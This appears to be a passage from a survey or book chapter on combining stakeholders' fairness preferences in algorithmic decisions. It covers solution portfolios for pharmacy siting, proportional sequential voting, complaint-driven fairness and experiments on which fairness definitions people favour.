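Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2025), in *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location*, study problems in which each solution imposes a cost on each group, such as the distance to a pharmacy. They call a set of solutions an α-approximate portfolio for a class of objectives if, for every objective h in the class, the set contains a solution x with

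h(x) ≤ α × (the lowest value of h that any feasible solution achieves)

If α is 1.15, an official with any objective in the class can find a solution on the list whose value under that objective is at most 15 per cent above the minimum.

When solutions bring benefits instead of costs, the factor is below 1. The earlier loan programmes were concentrated (10 and 1 units), level (4 and 4) and mixed (7 and 3). If the class contains every power mean from the total to maximin, including Nash welfare, the mixed programme by itself achieves at least 75 per cent of the best score under all of them. Its worst result is under maximin, where it scores 3 against the level programme's 4. Adding the level programme raises the guarantee to 91 per cent. The worst case is then the total, where the mixed programme scores 10 against the concentrated programme's 11.

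For costs, a similar family of objectives is

(h₁ᵖ + … + h_Nᵖ)^(1/p)

where N is the number of groups. At p = 1 this is the total cost. As p grows, the highest costs count for more, and in the limit only the worst-off group matters. A short list for the whole family can be built up as follows:

1. Find the best solution for the total and put it on the list.
2. Raise p gradually. The formula gives any fixed solution a lower or equal score as p rises, so the best attainable score also falls. Continue until it has fallen by a factor of 1 + ε.
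3. Add the best solution at that p, and repeat until only the worst-off group counts.

Until the next solution is added, the latest one on the list scores no worse than when it was added, and the best attainable score falls by less than a factor of 1 + ε, so the latest solution stays within that factor of the best. The total is at most N times the highest cost, so the best score can fall by at most a factor of N over the whole range. This limits the list to about log(N)/ε solutions. With N = 16 groups and ε = 0.15, about 20 are always enough.

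All these objectives treat the groups alike and differ only in how much priority they give to the worst off. Stakeholders may also disagree about whose costs matter. If the class includes every weighted sum of the N costs, Gupta and colleagues prove that a list can need 2^N − 1 solutions to include one within a factor of 2 of the best for every objective. Their example has one solution for each nonempty set of groups. Each solution imposes moderate costs on the groups in its set, which triple with each group added to the set, and enormous costs on all other groups. For someone who cares only about the groups in one set, a solution designed for a larger set costs at least three times as much as the one designed for that set, and a solution that leaves out any of those groups costs far more. The list therefore needs every solution, which means 7 for three groups and 65,535 for 16.

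A list of all Pareto-efficient solutions would cover every weighting, but it can be much longer than necessary. Suppose two groups must divide a cost of 1 between them. Every division is Pareto-efficient, so the full list is infinite. But for any weighting, putting the whole cost on the group with the smaller weight minimizes the weighted sum, so the two extreme divisions form a perfect portfolio for weighted sums. Someone who wants to protect the worse-off group would reject both and divide the cost evenly, which is the best solution for every p in the other family. Whoever chooses the class of objectives therefore decides whether the portfolio includes the even division.

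### Pharmacies and health calls

Gupta and colleagues applied their method to pharmacies in Mississippi. They define a medical desert as a small census area where more than 20 per cent of people are poor and the nearest branch of any of three large chains is more than 2 miles away, or more than 10 miles in rural areas. Mississippi has 348 of them. Areas with a Black majority make up 35 per cent of all census areas but 61 per cent of the deserts.

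The researchers looked for 10 new sites to add to the 206 existing branches, allowing the new pharmacies to lose up to 2 per cent of total revenue. They divided residents into 16 groups by congressional district, poverty, and urban or rural location, and measured each group's average distance to a pharmacy. For every p, at least one of four plans came within 15 per cent of the best. The table gives the number of pharmacy deserts each plan would remove in each district.

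| District | Deserts now | Total (p = 1) | p = 5.4 | p = 13.5 | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 140 | 20 | 22 | 23 | 27 |
| 3 | 124 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| 4 | 37 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 348 | 51 | 47 | 43 | 46 |

Officials can see from such a table that switching from the plan based on the total to the one based on the worst-off group would remove 7 more deserts in District 2 but 11 fewer in District 4. None of the plans removes a desert in District 1 or shortens any of its groups' average journeys by even 1 per cent. An official who gave District 1 extra weight would need a plan that is not on the list.

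The 15 per cent guarantee also depends on solving each optimisation problem exactly, as the researchers did for Mississippi. They offer a faster algorithm for problems too large to solve exactly. With a 2 per cent subsidy, however, their proof guarantees only that distances are at most 1,000 times the best and that losses are at most slightly more than twice the limit.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, extend portfolios to reinforcement learning, where a policy acts repeatedly and affects several parties. They use the power means from maximin to the total. The number of policies needed is at most proportional to

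ln κ / ln(1/α)

where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. This bound does not depend on the number of parties.

One test used data from ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that sends health messages to mothers by phone. Its health workers can call only some of the women each week, and the policy decides whom to call. The parties' rewards give priority to different social groups. A single well-chosen policy achieved at least 92 per cent of the best score under every power mean, a set of two achieved 98 per cent, and a set of seven came close to 100. Seven policies picked at random achieved 67 per cent. In a simulation of disaster aid to 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, one policy achieved 71 per cent and a set of two achieved 90.

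A third test, which simulated a taxi serving four routes, showed that the guarantee can fail in practice. A portfolio designed to reach 90 per cent reached only 87 per cent, probably because the learning algorithm had not found the best policies. In all three tests, Kim and colleagues chose from policies they had trained beforehand, so "best" means the best of those policies.

Someone still has to choose from the portfolio. It guarantees a suitable solution for an official who already has an objective, but it does not help two officials with different objectives agree. Gupta and colleagues suggest that residents could use the plans to campaign for pharmacies near them. Pharmacy sites are probably easier to argue about than the value of p, although districts that organise well would have an advantage. Stakeholders could also vote on the list, but they would need to agree on a voting rule.

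The short lists also depend on a narrow class of objectives. In *Balancing Notions of Equity*, Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2023) consider objectives that put the largest weight on the worst-off person, the next largest on the second worst-off, and so on. For some problems, the number of solutions needed then grows almost as fast as a power of the number of people, even if only a loose approximation is required.

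### Taking turns over many decisions

If stakeholders face a series of decisions, each can win some of them. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) starts from a proportional share, which means that each of n people should get at least 1/n of the utility she would have if she decided every issue alone. No method can always achieve this. For example, if two people want opposite outcomes on a single issue, one of them may get nothing.

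They therefore propose weaker guarantees. Suppose the credit officer, the branch manager and the newcomer have six issues to decide, and the newcomer values getting her way on them at 10, 8, 6, 4, 3 and 2. Her proportional share is a third of the total of 33, or 11.

- **Proportionality up to one issue.** She would have at least 11 if she could change one decision in her favour.
- **Round robin share.** The three take turns deciding an issue of their choice. If she goes last and the others always take the issues she values most, she decides the ones worth 6 and 2. She is guaranteed their total, 8.
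- **Pessimistic proportional share.** She is guaranteed what she would get from deciding a third of the issues, even if they were the two she cares about least. This is 5.

Proportionality up to one issue can be a weak guarantee when one decision matters much more than the rest. If the newcomer loses the issue worth 10, the outcome needs to give her only 1 unit in total from the other issues to satisfy the condition.

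Having people take turns deciding issues meets all three guarantees, but it can be wasteful. Suppose two people each decide one issue, and each chooses an option worth 1 to herself and nothing to the other. If each issue also has a compromise worth 0.9 to both, they get 1 each when they could have had 1.8 each. Maximising Nash welfare avoids such waste and meets proportionality up to one issue, but it guarantees only 1/n of the other two shares. Leximin also avoids waste and guarantees both of those shares in full, but it meets proportionality up to one issue only with a factor of one half. Conitzer and colleagues assume that everyone knows all the issues at the start.

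*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) also covers decisions that arrive one at a time. In each round, people approve one or more options and the group picks one. A majority that always votes together would win every round under ordinary voting. AIhub's 2024 summary of the same title gives the example of a group in which 30 per cent always want one activity and 70 per cent another. Over ten rounds, the minority should win three.

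Real groups seldom agree so consistently, so Chandak and colleagues define an entitlement for any set of voters who sometimes approve the same option. If the set is a share α of all voters and agrees in k rounds, it is entitled to αk decisions, rounded down. Proportional justified representation (PJR) and extended justified representation (EJR) count decisions towards this entitlement differently. The weak versions apply only to voters who agree in every round. Over ten rounds, they entitle a 30 per cent minority that always agrees to three decisions.

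| Axiom | Rounds in which the minority agrees | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Weak PJR | 10 | In three rounds, some member approves the decision |
| Weak EJR | 10 | At least one member approves three decisions |
| PJR | 7 | In two rounds, some member approves the decision |
| EJR | 7 | At least one member approves two decisions |

Under weak PJR, three different members could each approve only one decision. Weak EJR rules that out by guaranteeing one member three approved decisions, but it guarantees the other members nothing individually. If all members approve the same single option in every round, as in the example, both axioms guarantee each of them three. A minority that agrees in only three rounds has no guarantee, because its proportional share of those rounds is 0.9, which rounds down to zero.

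A simple way to share decisions is to give people's votes less weight as they win. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes a rule by Lackner that gives a person a weight of 1/(1 + s) after s wins. Suppose ten stakeholders review the lender's policy every quarter. Seven always want policy A, and three always want B. The majority's combined weight falls from 7 to 3.5 to 2.33, so B wins the third quarter with a weight of 3. Over ten quarters, B wins the third, the sixth and either the ninth or the tenth.

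When voters approve several options and groups overlap, this rule can fail even weak PJR. Chandak and colleagues prove that another rule, Sequential Phragmén, always satisfies PJR. Each decision creates one unit of "load", which the rule divides among the people who approve the winning option. The rule picks the option that keeps the highest resulting load as low as possible. In the lending example, a win for A adds 1/7 to each supporter's load and a win for B adds 1/3, which produces the same sequence of winners. The rule uses no information about future rounds, so the guarantee holds whenever the series stops.

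Stronger guarantees require more information in advance. The Method of Equal Shares, which gives everyone an equal budget to spend on decisions, meets weak EJR but has to know the number of rounds beforehand. It can also fail people who approve options only in the early rounds. Suppose one of three voters wants option a in the first three rounds and approves nothing in the next three, while the other two always want b. The pair can split the price of each decision, so b wins every early round. When their budgets run out, the third voter no longer approves anything, and so gets no decisions even though PJR entitles that voter to one.

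Proportional Approval Voting meets all four axioms, but it needs everyone's votes for all rounds at the start. It chooses the sequence with the highest total satisfaction, counting a person's first approved decision as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3, and so on. A later result shows that no rule can meet full EJR without seeing future votes.

Chandak and colleagues also tested these rules on the Moral Machine data. Each person had answered too few questions to train an individual model, so the researchers trained one model per country and used each model as a voter. Proportional rules distributed satisfaction more equally among countries than a single model trained on everyone's answers, with only slightly lower average satisfaction. The single model behaved much like majority voting. Treating a country as one voter hides minorities within it. The axioms also count every decision equally,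 so a majority could win all the decisions that matter most.

### Sharing influence through one fixed rule

Taking turns can be fair to stakeholders but treat decision subjects inconsistently. If policy B ignores credit history and applies only in the third quarter, the lender may approve an applicant with a short history in July after refusing an identical applicant in June.

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that one fixed scoring rule can avoid this and still give each group a proportional share of influence. It represents each group's priorities as an arrow, as Feffer and colleagues did when they showed that averaging arrows can silence a minority. It then combines the arrows using the angular mean rather than the ordinary average. The angular mean is the direction that minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to the groups' arrows.

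If two groups' arrows are an angle θ apart, a minority with share α moves the angular mean αθ away from the majority's arrow. In Feffer and colleagues' model, a 30 per cent minority therefore wins 30 per cent of the disputes at any angle, even when the groups are almost opposed. For any number of groups, Baharav and colleagues prove that a group with share α has an arrow within (1 − α) × 180° of the angular mean. If cases are equally likely to point in any direction, the group therefore agrees with the rule on at least a share α of all pairs of cases.

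This guarantee counts pairs on which everyone agrees, so it can be very easy to meet. The researchers tested it on preference data from 404 participants in a kidney allocation study, each guaranteed agreement on 1/404 of the pairs. Under the angular mean, the worst-placed participant received 135 times that share. That is still only a third of the pairs, less than a random ranking would achieve on average. Ordinary averaging did almost as well, with 134 times the guaranteed share, because most participants had similar priorities.

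The methods gave different results when the researchers kept only the two features that produced the most varied disagreement. Ordinary averaging gave the worst-placed participant 0.3 times their entitlement, and the angular mean gave 3.3 times. The guarantee also holds only on average over many cases. Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed scoring rule can always give every group its share within each batch of cases, although the shortfall shrinks as batches get larger.

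### Responding to complaints

Awasthi and colleagues let complaints determine which fairness criteria a system satisfies. They draw a graph with a point for each criterion and a line between any two that are incompatible. At each step, the system either waits or "fixes" one criterion by changing the decision rule to satisfy it, which "unfixes" every criterion connected to it. Each fix has a cost, such as staff time, new data or lost accuracy. The system then receives complaints, which also have costs, and tries to keep the total cost low.

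When base rates differ, the lender's system can satisfy at most one of demographic parity, equal error rates and predictive parity. It therefore has four possible states, one for each criterion and one in which it satisfies none. With k criteria there can be up to 2^k states, too many to try one by one. Awasthi and colleagues treat the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action leads to a new state with its own costs. They assume that complaints about a criterion depend on only a few other criteria, so the system can estimate the costs of all the states after trying a small selection.

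If each state produces complaints at a stable rate, the simplest algorithm tries the selected states for a while and then stays in the one that seems best. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3). A more complex algorithm keeps updating its estimates and reduces this to about √T when each criterion interacts with few others. Leaving constants aside, the average regret per round after 10,000 rounds is 4.6 per cent with the simple algorithm and 1 per cent with the complex one. During the trial periods, the system would judge real applicants by criteria it later abandons.

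Awasthi and colleagues describe their approach as a dynamic definition of fairness. Yet when complaint rates are stable, the best policy is to move to the state with the lowest loss and stay there. Criteria left unfixed in that state are never fixed, however long the affected parties complain.

The researchers also analyse complaints that follow no stable pattern. The obvious approach of fixing a criterion once complaints about it have cost as much as the fix would can fail badly when two criteria conflict. Suppose the first criterion costs 100 to fix and the second costs 1. Complaints arrive in cycles, with 100 about the first criterion followed by one about the second. Over 50 cycles, the obvious approach keeps switching between the criteria and costs 10,100. Fixing the first criterion once and tolerating complaints about the second costs 150.

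Their algorithm prevents this by adding a barrier that complaints about a criterion must overcome if fixing it would undo an earlier high-cost fix. They prove that the algorithm's total cost is at most (2B + 4) times the lowest possible cost with perfect foresight, where B is the highest cost of a single complaint and every fix costs at least 1. If B is 1, the factor is 6.

The experiments tested only the algorithms for stable complaint rates. Awasthi and colleagues generated 50 or 100 imaginary criteria with random conflicts and complaint costs. The more complex algorithm did better than the simple one when criteria interacted little, but worse when they interacted a lot. No people complained in these tests, so the results give no evidence that complaints reflect unfairness.

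Complaints may be a poor guide if some groups complain less than others. Suppose equal error rates would leave 60 people a month with a justified grievance, mostly established customers, and predictive parity would leave 100, mostly newcomers. If half the established customers and a fifth of the newcomers complain, the lender receives about 30 complaints under equal error rates and about 20 under predictive parity. If all complaints cost the same, the system will settle on predictive parity and wrong 40 more people every month. Its regret will still be close to zero, because regret measures only the costs the system can observe. In this example, the system makes the wrong choice whenever newcomers complain less than about 60 per cent as often as established customers.

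Such differences are plausible in lending, where rejected applicants seldom see how the lender treated similar people and someone new to the country may not know where to complain. Groups that organise campaigns also gain more influence over the system, since each additional complaint increases the penalty for ignoring them.

The lender could look for violations itself instead of waiting for complaints. Awasthi and colleagues allow the cost of a criterion to include the number of records that violate it, along with bad publicity and legal consequences. But to compare those costs, the lender has to decide how many wrongful refusals are as serious as a one-point gap in approval rates, and its stakeholders disagree about that too.

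## Experiments on which definition people choose

Researchers have put the same questions to dozens or hundreds of people to find out how they weigh wrongful refusals against gaps in approval rates. Participants choose which of two algorithms is more discriminatory, judge ways of dividing money between applicants, rate models from a description of their accuracy and errors, or move a cut-off and watch the fairness measures change. The results conflict. In one experiment most people's choices matched demographic parity, and in another more people wanted equal false positive rates.

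### Picking the more discriminatory algorithm

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, looked for the fairness criterion that best predicts each person's judgements. They recruited 100 people for each of two scenarios through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In one scenario an algorithm predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and in the other it predicted the risk of skin cancer.

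Each test showed ten hypothetical people with their race and gender, what actually happened to each of them, and the predictions of two algorithms. Both algorithms were equally accurate overall. The participant picked the one that seemed more discriminatory and explained the choice in a text box. Nobody saw more than 20 tests. The researchers then compared the choices with four criteria:

- Demographic parity, where a positive prediction is one of high risk.
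- Equal accuracy: each group has the same share of wrong predictions.
- Equal false discovery rates (the share of positive predictions that are wrong), which is the same as predictive parity.
- Equal false negative rates.

There were 9,262 possible tests, and many of them would reveal little. If all four criteria point to the same algorithm as the worse one, the answer does not help to tell them apart. The researchers therefore chose each test in the light of the earlier answers, using a procedure called EC2 (Equivalence Class Edge Cutting). It considers every possible complete set of answers, links any two sets that point to different criteria, and picks the test that should break the most links. Listing all the sets is impossible with so many tests, so they used an approximation:

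1. Give each criterion a probability of 25 per cent.
2. For every available test, work out how likely a follower of each criterion would be to pick each algorithm. The model assumes that followers tend to pick the algorithm that is more unequal by their criterion, but sometimes pick the other.
3. Run the test that should concentrate the probabilities most, as measured by the sum of their squares.
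4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule and repeat.

Suppose that four criteria start with a probability of 25 per cent each, and that on some test, followers of demographic parity would pick algorithm 1 with a probability of 80 per cent and followers of the other criteria with a probability of 40 per cent. If the participant picks algorithm 1, demographic parity rises to 40 per cent and the others fall to 20 each. If she picks algorithm 2, demographic parity falls to 10 per cent and the others rise to 30 each. Either way, the sum of the squared probabilities rises from 0.25 to 0.28. A test on which followers of all four criteria would answer alike would leave the sum at 0.25, so the procedure selects the first test. If she picked algorithm 1 on four such tests in a row, demographic parity would reach 84 per cent. In simulations, about 20 adaptive tests were enough to identify the criterion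 a participant followed, while at least 600 were needed when tests were chosen at random.

The researchers counted a participant as matched if one criterion ended above 80 per cent.

| Criterion | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Equal false discovery rates | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| No match | 14% | 24% |

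Srivastava and colleagues had instead predicted, in hypotheses registered before the experiment, that most people would favour equal false positive or false negative rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. Participants' written explanations help show what they considered. One participant matched to demographic parity objected that an algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend", without mentioning whether the prediction was right. One unmatched participant switched between false negatives and accuracy from test to test.

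Demographic parity is also the easiest of the four to check, because it requires only the predictions. To see whether this mattered, the researchers tested a version with a menu showing every measure already calculated. For crime, 17 of 20 people still matched demographic parity, but for cancer only 9 of 20 did. The researchers read this as support in both scenarios. However, 9 of 20 is less than half, so some of the 73 per cent may be due to the effort of working out the alternatives.

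The list of candidates also left out equal false positive rates, the criterion at the centre of the COMPAS dispute. A further run with 50 people per scenario included it but dropped demographic parity. In the crime scenario, 32 per cent of people then matched equal false positive rates, 18 per cent matched equal false negative rates and half matched no criterion. In the cancer scenario, 28 per cent matched equal accuracy and 52 per cent matched no criterion. The high share of unmatched people suggests that demographic parity had captured something the other criteria miss. But no run offered both demographic parity and equal false positive rates, so the first run could have matched people who cared about false positives to demographic parity, because an algorithm that labels more of one group high risk will often make more false positives in that group too.

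All these tests held overall accuracy constant. In a separate survey, participants chose between an algorithm that was right for 89 per cent of women and 99 per cent of men, one that was right for 90 per cent of women and 92 per cent of men, and one that was right for 86 per cent of both. More people chose the first, which was the most accurate overall, when errors affected cancer treatment or jail time than when they affected flu care or bail. The third algorithm was three points less accurate for women than the first, so anyone who chose it accepted lower accuracy for the worse-off group to close the gap.

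### Dividing money between applicants

Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked about fairness between individuals instead of groups. In their scenario, two people each wanted a $50,000 business loan, and a loan officer had $50,000 to divide between them. Each of 200 Mechanical Turk workers saw one pair of repayment rates and rated three divisions from 1 to 9: all the money to the applicant with the higher rate, an equal split, and a split in proportion to the rates.

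| Repayment rates | Proportional split | Significant differences in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,190 and $23,810 | Proportional above equal, equal above all to one |
| 70% and 40% | $31,818 and $18,182 | Proportional above both others |
| 90% and 10% | $45,000 and $5,000 | Proportional and all to one above equal |
| 100% and 20% | $41,667 and $8,333 | Proportional above equal |

Saxena and colleagues take this as support for "calibrated fairness", which gives people resources in proportion to their merit and is different from the calibration of scores. Two weaker definitions in the study also permit the proportional split: individual fairness, and a rule against favouring a worse applicant over a better one. The researchers argue that someone who held the second would rate all three divisions about equally, because it permits all of them. But a person can hold that rule and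 still prefer some permitted outcomes to others. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings concern outcomes and not the definitions themselves.

In a second study, Saxena and colleagues told 1,800 other workers that one applicant was black and the other white. The workers still preferred the proportional split. When one applicant was far more likely to repay, they rated giving him everything as fairer than an equal split, but only if he was black. None of the three definitions can explain this, because race is irrelevant under all of them once the repayment rates are known. Saxena and colleagues interpret the result as some support for affirmative action. However, they compared the ratings within each condition and did not report a direct test of whether race changed the difference between the ratings.

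### Judging described models

In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (Harrison, Hanson and colleagues, 2020), 502 Mechanical Turk workers each compared two models that a city could use to decide which defendants should get bail. Bar charts showed the models' results as percentages. One model made some property equal for white and African-American defendants and let a second property differ, and the other did the reverse. The properties were accuracy, the false positive rate (how often the model wrongly denied bail), the chance of getting bail, and whether the model used race. These four properties gave six pairs. Each pair had one version that disadvantaged white defendants and one that disadvantaged African-American defendants, and about 40 people saw each version.

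Participants preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, by 54 to 15 per cent in one version and 57 to 18 in the other. The rest were unsure. They also preferred equal false positive rates to demographic parity, which here means equal chances of bail, by 47 to 16 per cent when the inequality hurt white defendants, but had no significant preference when it hurt African-American defendants. In each of the nine versions without a significant preference, at least 24 per cent of people favoured each side.

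Participants also distinguished between a fair model and an unbiased one. Thirty-nine per cent rated at least one model as at most somewhat biased but also at most somewhat fair. One of them explained that wrongly denying bail to 35 per cent of each group was not biased, but still seemed a high error rate.

In *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?*, Haider, Clifton and Yin (2024) tested whether people want equality in whichever mistake does the most harm. They showed similar charts to 213 US residents. Each participant considered a system that predicts who needs intensive care, recognises the faces of medical staff, or detects fraud in online renting. Participants chose between equal rates of positive predictions, equal false discovery rates and equal false omission rates (the share of mistakes among negative predictions).

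On a scale from 0 to 2, people rated the harm to a patient wrongly denied intensive care at 1.9, and the harm to one who received it unnecessarily at 1.1. But their preferences did not differ significantly between the three systems or correlate with the risks they saw. Haider and colleagues found some differences within subgroups, such as white participants and people who expected the system to favour them. Four of their 18 subgroup comparisons were significant, while chance alone would produce about one.

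Information about how a gap arose seems to matter more. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, most of them familiar with machine learning, to rate models that detect cancer in two racial groups. Some questions also gave the accuracy of separate models, each trained on one group alone. When the separate models were right for 88 per cent of group A and 78 per cent of group B, participants rated three joint models: one with 88 per cent accuracy for both groups, one with 83 per cent for both, and one that matched the separate models.

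Participants rated equal accuracy as fairer when the separate models were equally accurate or when they saw no figures for those models. When the separate models differed in accuracy by 10 points, participants gave the highest average rating to the joint model that kept the gap. This is surprising because the first joint model would improve the result for B without making it worse for A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the separate models as a reference point. When the group with better predictions also had more training data, the model that kept the gap no longer rated significantly higher, which suggests that people were less willing to accept a gap that unequal data might have caused.

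### Building a definition from people's judgements

A participant who rejects every definition on a researcher's list has no way to propose another. Yaghini, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-dependent Mathematical Formulations of Fairness*, construct a definition from people's answers instead. They start from an economic model of equal opportunity with three parts. Circumstance, c, covers features that should not affect what happens to someone. Desert, d, measures what a person deserves, and utility, u, what the person gains from the decision. If F is the distribution of utility, fairness requires

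F(u | c, d) = F(u | c′, d)

for all circumstances c and c′. People who deserve the same should therefore have the same prospects, whatever their circumstances. Equal error rates are the special case in which desert depends only on whether a defendant will reoffend, and utility only on the prediction.

Yaghini and colleagues put 55 questions to each of 99 Mechanical Turk workers, using defendants from the COMPAS data. Five questions asked whether a feature may ethically affect the decision. In 25 others, participants said which of two defendants deserved more leniency, and in the last 25, which would benefit more from the algorithm's decision. An algorithm then found the weights on the features that best explained each person's answers. These are the average weights for desert, where a positive number counts towards leniency:

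| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Charged with a felony | −0.46 |
| Will reoffend | −0.41 |
| Prior convictions | −0.25 |
| Male | −0.19 |
| Under 25 | 0.13 |
| Not white | 0.11 |

When asked directly, most participants said that race and gender should not matter. But when choosing between defendants, participants on average gave some weight to both. A researcher who used only one of these formats would therefore have reached a conclusion that depended on the format.

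The fitted weights explained the answers much better than equal error rates did. According to the reported likelihoods, they gave a typical answer about what people deserve a probability of 75 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for a model that considered only reoffending and 50 per cent for a coin toss. The comparison is biased towards the new definition because the researchers fitted its weights to the same answers.

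They then tried two ways of combining the participants' notions. The first takes a majority vote on which features count as circumstance and averages everyone's weights. The second assumes that society has one underlying set of weights and that each person's weights lie within a fixed distance of it, then estimates all of these weights together. The results were broadly similar, but the second method put much more weight on prior convictions. Yaghini and colleagues attribute this to its emphasis on points of agreement, since most participants thought a long record counted against leniency. Some participants had objected that biased courts give certain races longer records, and emphasising agreement gives such objections less influence. The first method is open to Feffer and colleagues' criticism that averaging can silence a minority.

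### Moving a cut-off

A choice between two fixed models also leaves out any compromise between them. Hsiao, Roth and colleagues (*Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*) built an interactive tool that lets participants set risk thresholds and see how competing fairness measures change. The tool reduces the decision to a single dimension.

In the earlier lending example, a participant could move such a slider from the regulator's cut-offs through the applicants' to the credit officers', stopping at any point. The gap in approval rates would grow from 0 to 12 and then to 35 points. The gap in wrongful refusals would shrink from 12 points to 0 and then widen to 27, while the gap in repayment among approved borrowers would fall from 20 points to 13 and then to 0.

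Hsiao and colleagues want to know which Pareto-optimal settings people consider fair, and whether the tool's design can change that judgment. The abstract contains no findings on either question. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton School, lists the study as a funded research proposal.

*Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021), an online study of 80 people, found that the type of chart significantly changed how fair a model seemed. In *I think this is fair*, participants set the limit at which a fairness measure stops being acceptable. They chose strict limits, especially where they expected more harm, but did not agree on specific values. When base rates differ, it can be impossible to meet strict limits on several measures at once. A tool like Hsiao and colleagues' would let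 people discover this before they answer.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 100 per scenario | Which algorithm is more discriminatory? | Most match demographic parity |
| Saxena and colleagues | 200 and 1,800 | How fair is each division of the money? | Proportional split rated highest overall |
| Harrison and colleagues | 502 | Which model would you choose? | Equal false positives preferred to equal accuracy |
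| Haider and colleagues | 213 | Which model would you choose? | No clear effect of scenario or risk |
| Tong and colleagues | 85 | How fair is each model? | Depends on the accuracy of separate models |
| Yaghini and colleagues | 99 | Who deserves leniency, and who benefits? | Several features matter besides reoffending |
| Hsiao and colleagues | Not reported | Where should the threshold be? | No results reported |

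The sharpest conflict is between two studies. Srivastava and colleagues found that participants' choices mostly matched demographic parity, but in one version of Harrison and colleagues' study, participants preferred equal false positive rates to demographic parity. The results differ partly because only Harrison and colleagues let people choose between those two definitions.

Harrison and colleagues suggest that the display may also be responsible. When ten people are divided among four combinations of race and gender, each group has only two or three people, so its error rate can depend on a single person and takes some effort to work out. A bar chart makes error rates as easy to read as approval rates. The wording also differed. The word "discriminatory" directs attention to how an algorithm treats groups, while someone choosing a model to use may also care how often it is wrong.

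The evidence is mixed on whether the scenario affects which definition people choose. A Brookings review, *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024), concludes that people's views appear to depend on the decision in question. Van Berkel and colleagues found such an effect, but Haider and colleagues mostly did not. Some scenarios also permit answers that others rule out. A loan officer can split $50,000 in proportion to merit, but a judge cannot divide a defendant's release in this way.

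The samples differed too, and none represented the public. Srivastava and colleagues' sample was 74 per cent liberal, compared with 33 per cent for the US population. Support for demographic parity was similar among liberals and conservatives in that sample, but only 19 per cent of participants were conservative. In Yaghini and colleagues' study, liberals gave a weight of 0.16 towards leniency if a defendant was non-white, while conservatives gave 0.01. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) likewise found that political views and personal experience affect which features people think a bail algorithm may fairly use.

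The studies differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. To find out, researchers would have to present the same criteria to the same population in several formats.

### What a majority can justify

Suppose a lender repeats Srivastava and colleagues' experiment with 100 randomly chosen applicants of its own, and the choices of 80 match demographic parity. The lender can be about 95 per cent confident that between 71 and 87 per cent of all its applicants would also match it on that test. Results from Mechanical Turk workers do not support even that conclusion, because the workers are not a random sample of the lender's applicants and have nothing at stake. *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (Peng, Naecker and colleagues, 2020) also cautions against relying on the rankings people report.

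Surveys like these can still correct a designer's assumptions. A court that assumes everyone defines fairness as equal accuracy has good reason to reconsider after reading Harrison and colleagues. Negotiators can also find options in the results that the experts had overlooked.

These experiments cannot settle which definition to adopt. Choosing the most popular definition is itself an aggregation rule, plurality voting, and its result depends on which definitions are offered. When Srivastava and colleagues removed demographic parity from the options for the crime scenario, the new most popular definition had only 32 per cent support. Plurality voting also ignores how strongly everyone else objects, and Yaghini and colleagues say it is wrong for a majority to determine a minority's rights.

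Harrison and colleagues add that deciding by a bare majority would leave many people unhappy, and that people who choose between two models can still want neither. In the version where 54 per cent preferred the model with equal false positive rates, 81 per cent would rather have had a human judge than either model.

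## Whether people's answers are understood, stable and well modelled

A person choosing between two models may misread the description, choose differently next week, or have reasons that the researcher's formula cannot express. Guarantees about elicited notions of fairness assume that such problems are rare.

### Understanding the criteria

Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested whether lay people understand group fairness criteria. They presented each criterion as a rule that a hiring manager had to follow and asked nine questions about it, such as whether the rule always lets the manager make offers only to the best-qualified applicants. In the first survey, 147 people read about demographic parity and answered an average of 6.2 of the nine questions correctly. Seven of the questions were true/false or yes/no,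 so people would get a fair number right by guessing.

Fifty-seven participants said they relied at least partly on their own idea of fairness instead of the rule. They averaged under 5 correct answers, compared with 7.1 for people who applied only the rule. They were also worse at explaining the rule and less likely to dislike it, so Saha and colleagues attribute their answers to confusion rather than protest.

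In the second survey, each of 349 people saw one of four rules: demographic parity, equal false negative rates, equal false positive rates, or both error rates equal. The nine questions did not work well as a single test. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of questions tests the same thing, was 0.38, down from 0.71 in the first survey. The researchers dropped the questions that fitted badly, which left between four and eight for each rule. Participants averaged 53 per cent on the remaining questions. Scores were 11 points lower for equal false negative rates than for demographic parity, although some of this gap may arise because the two rules kept different questions. Equal false negative rates, the criterion that matters most to the lender's applicants, may therefore be the hardest for them to understand.

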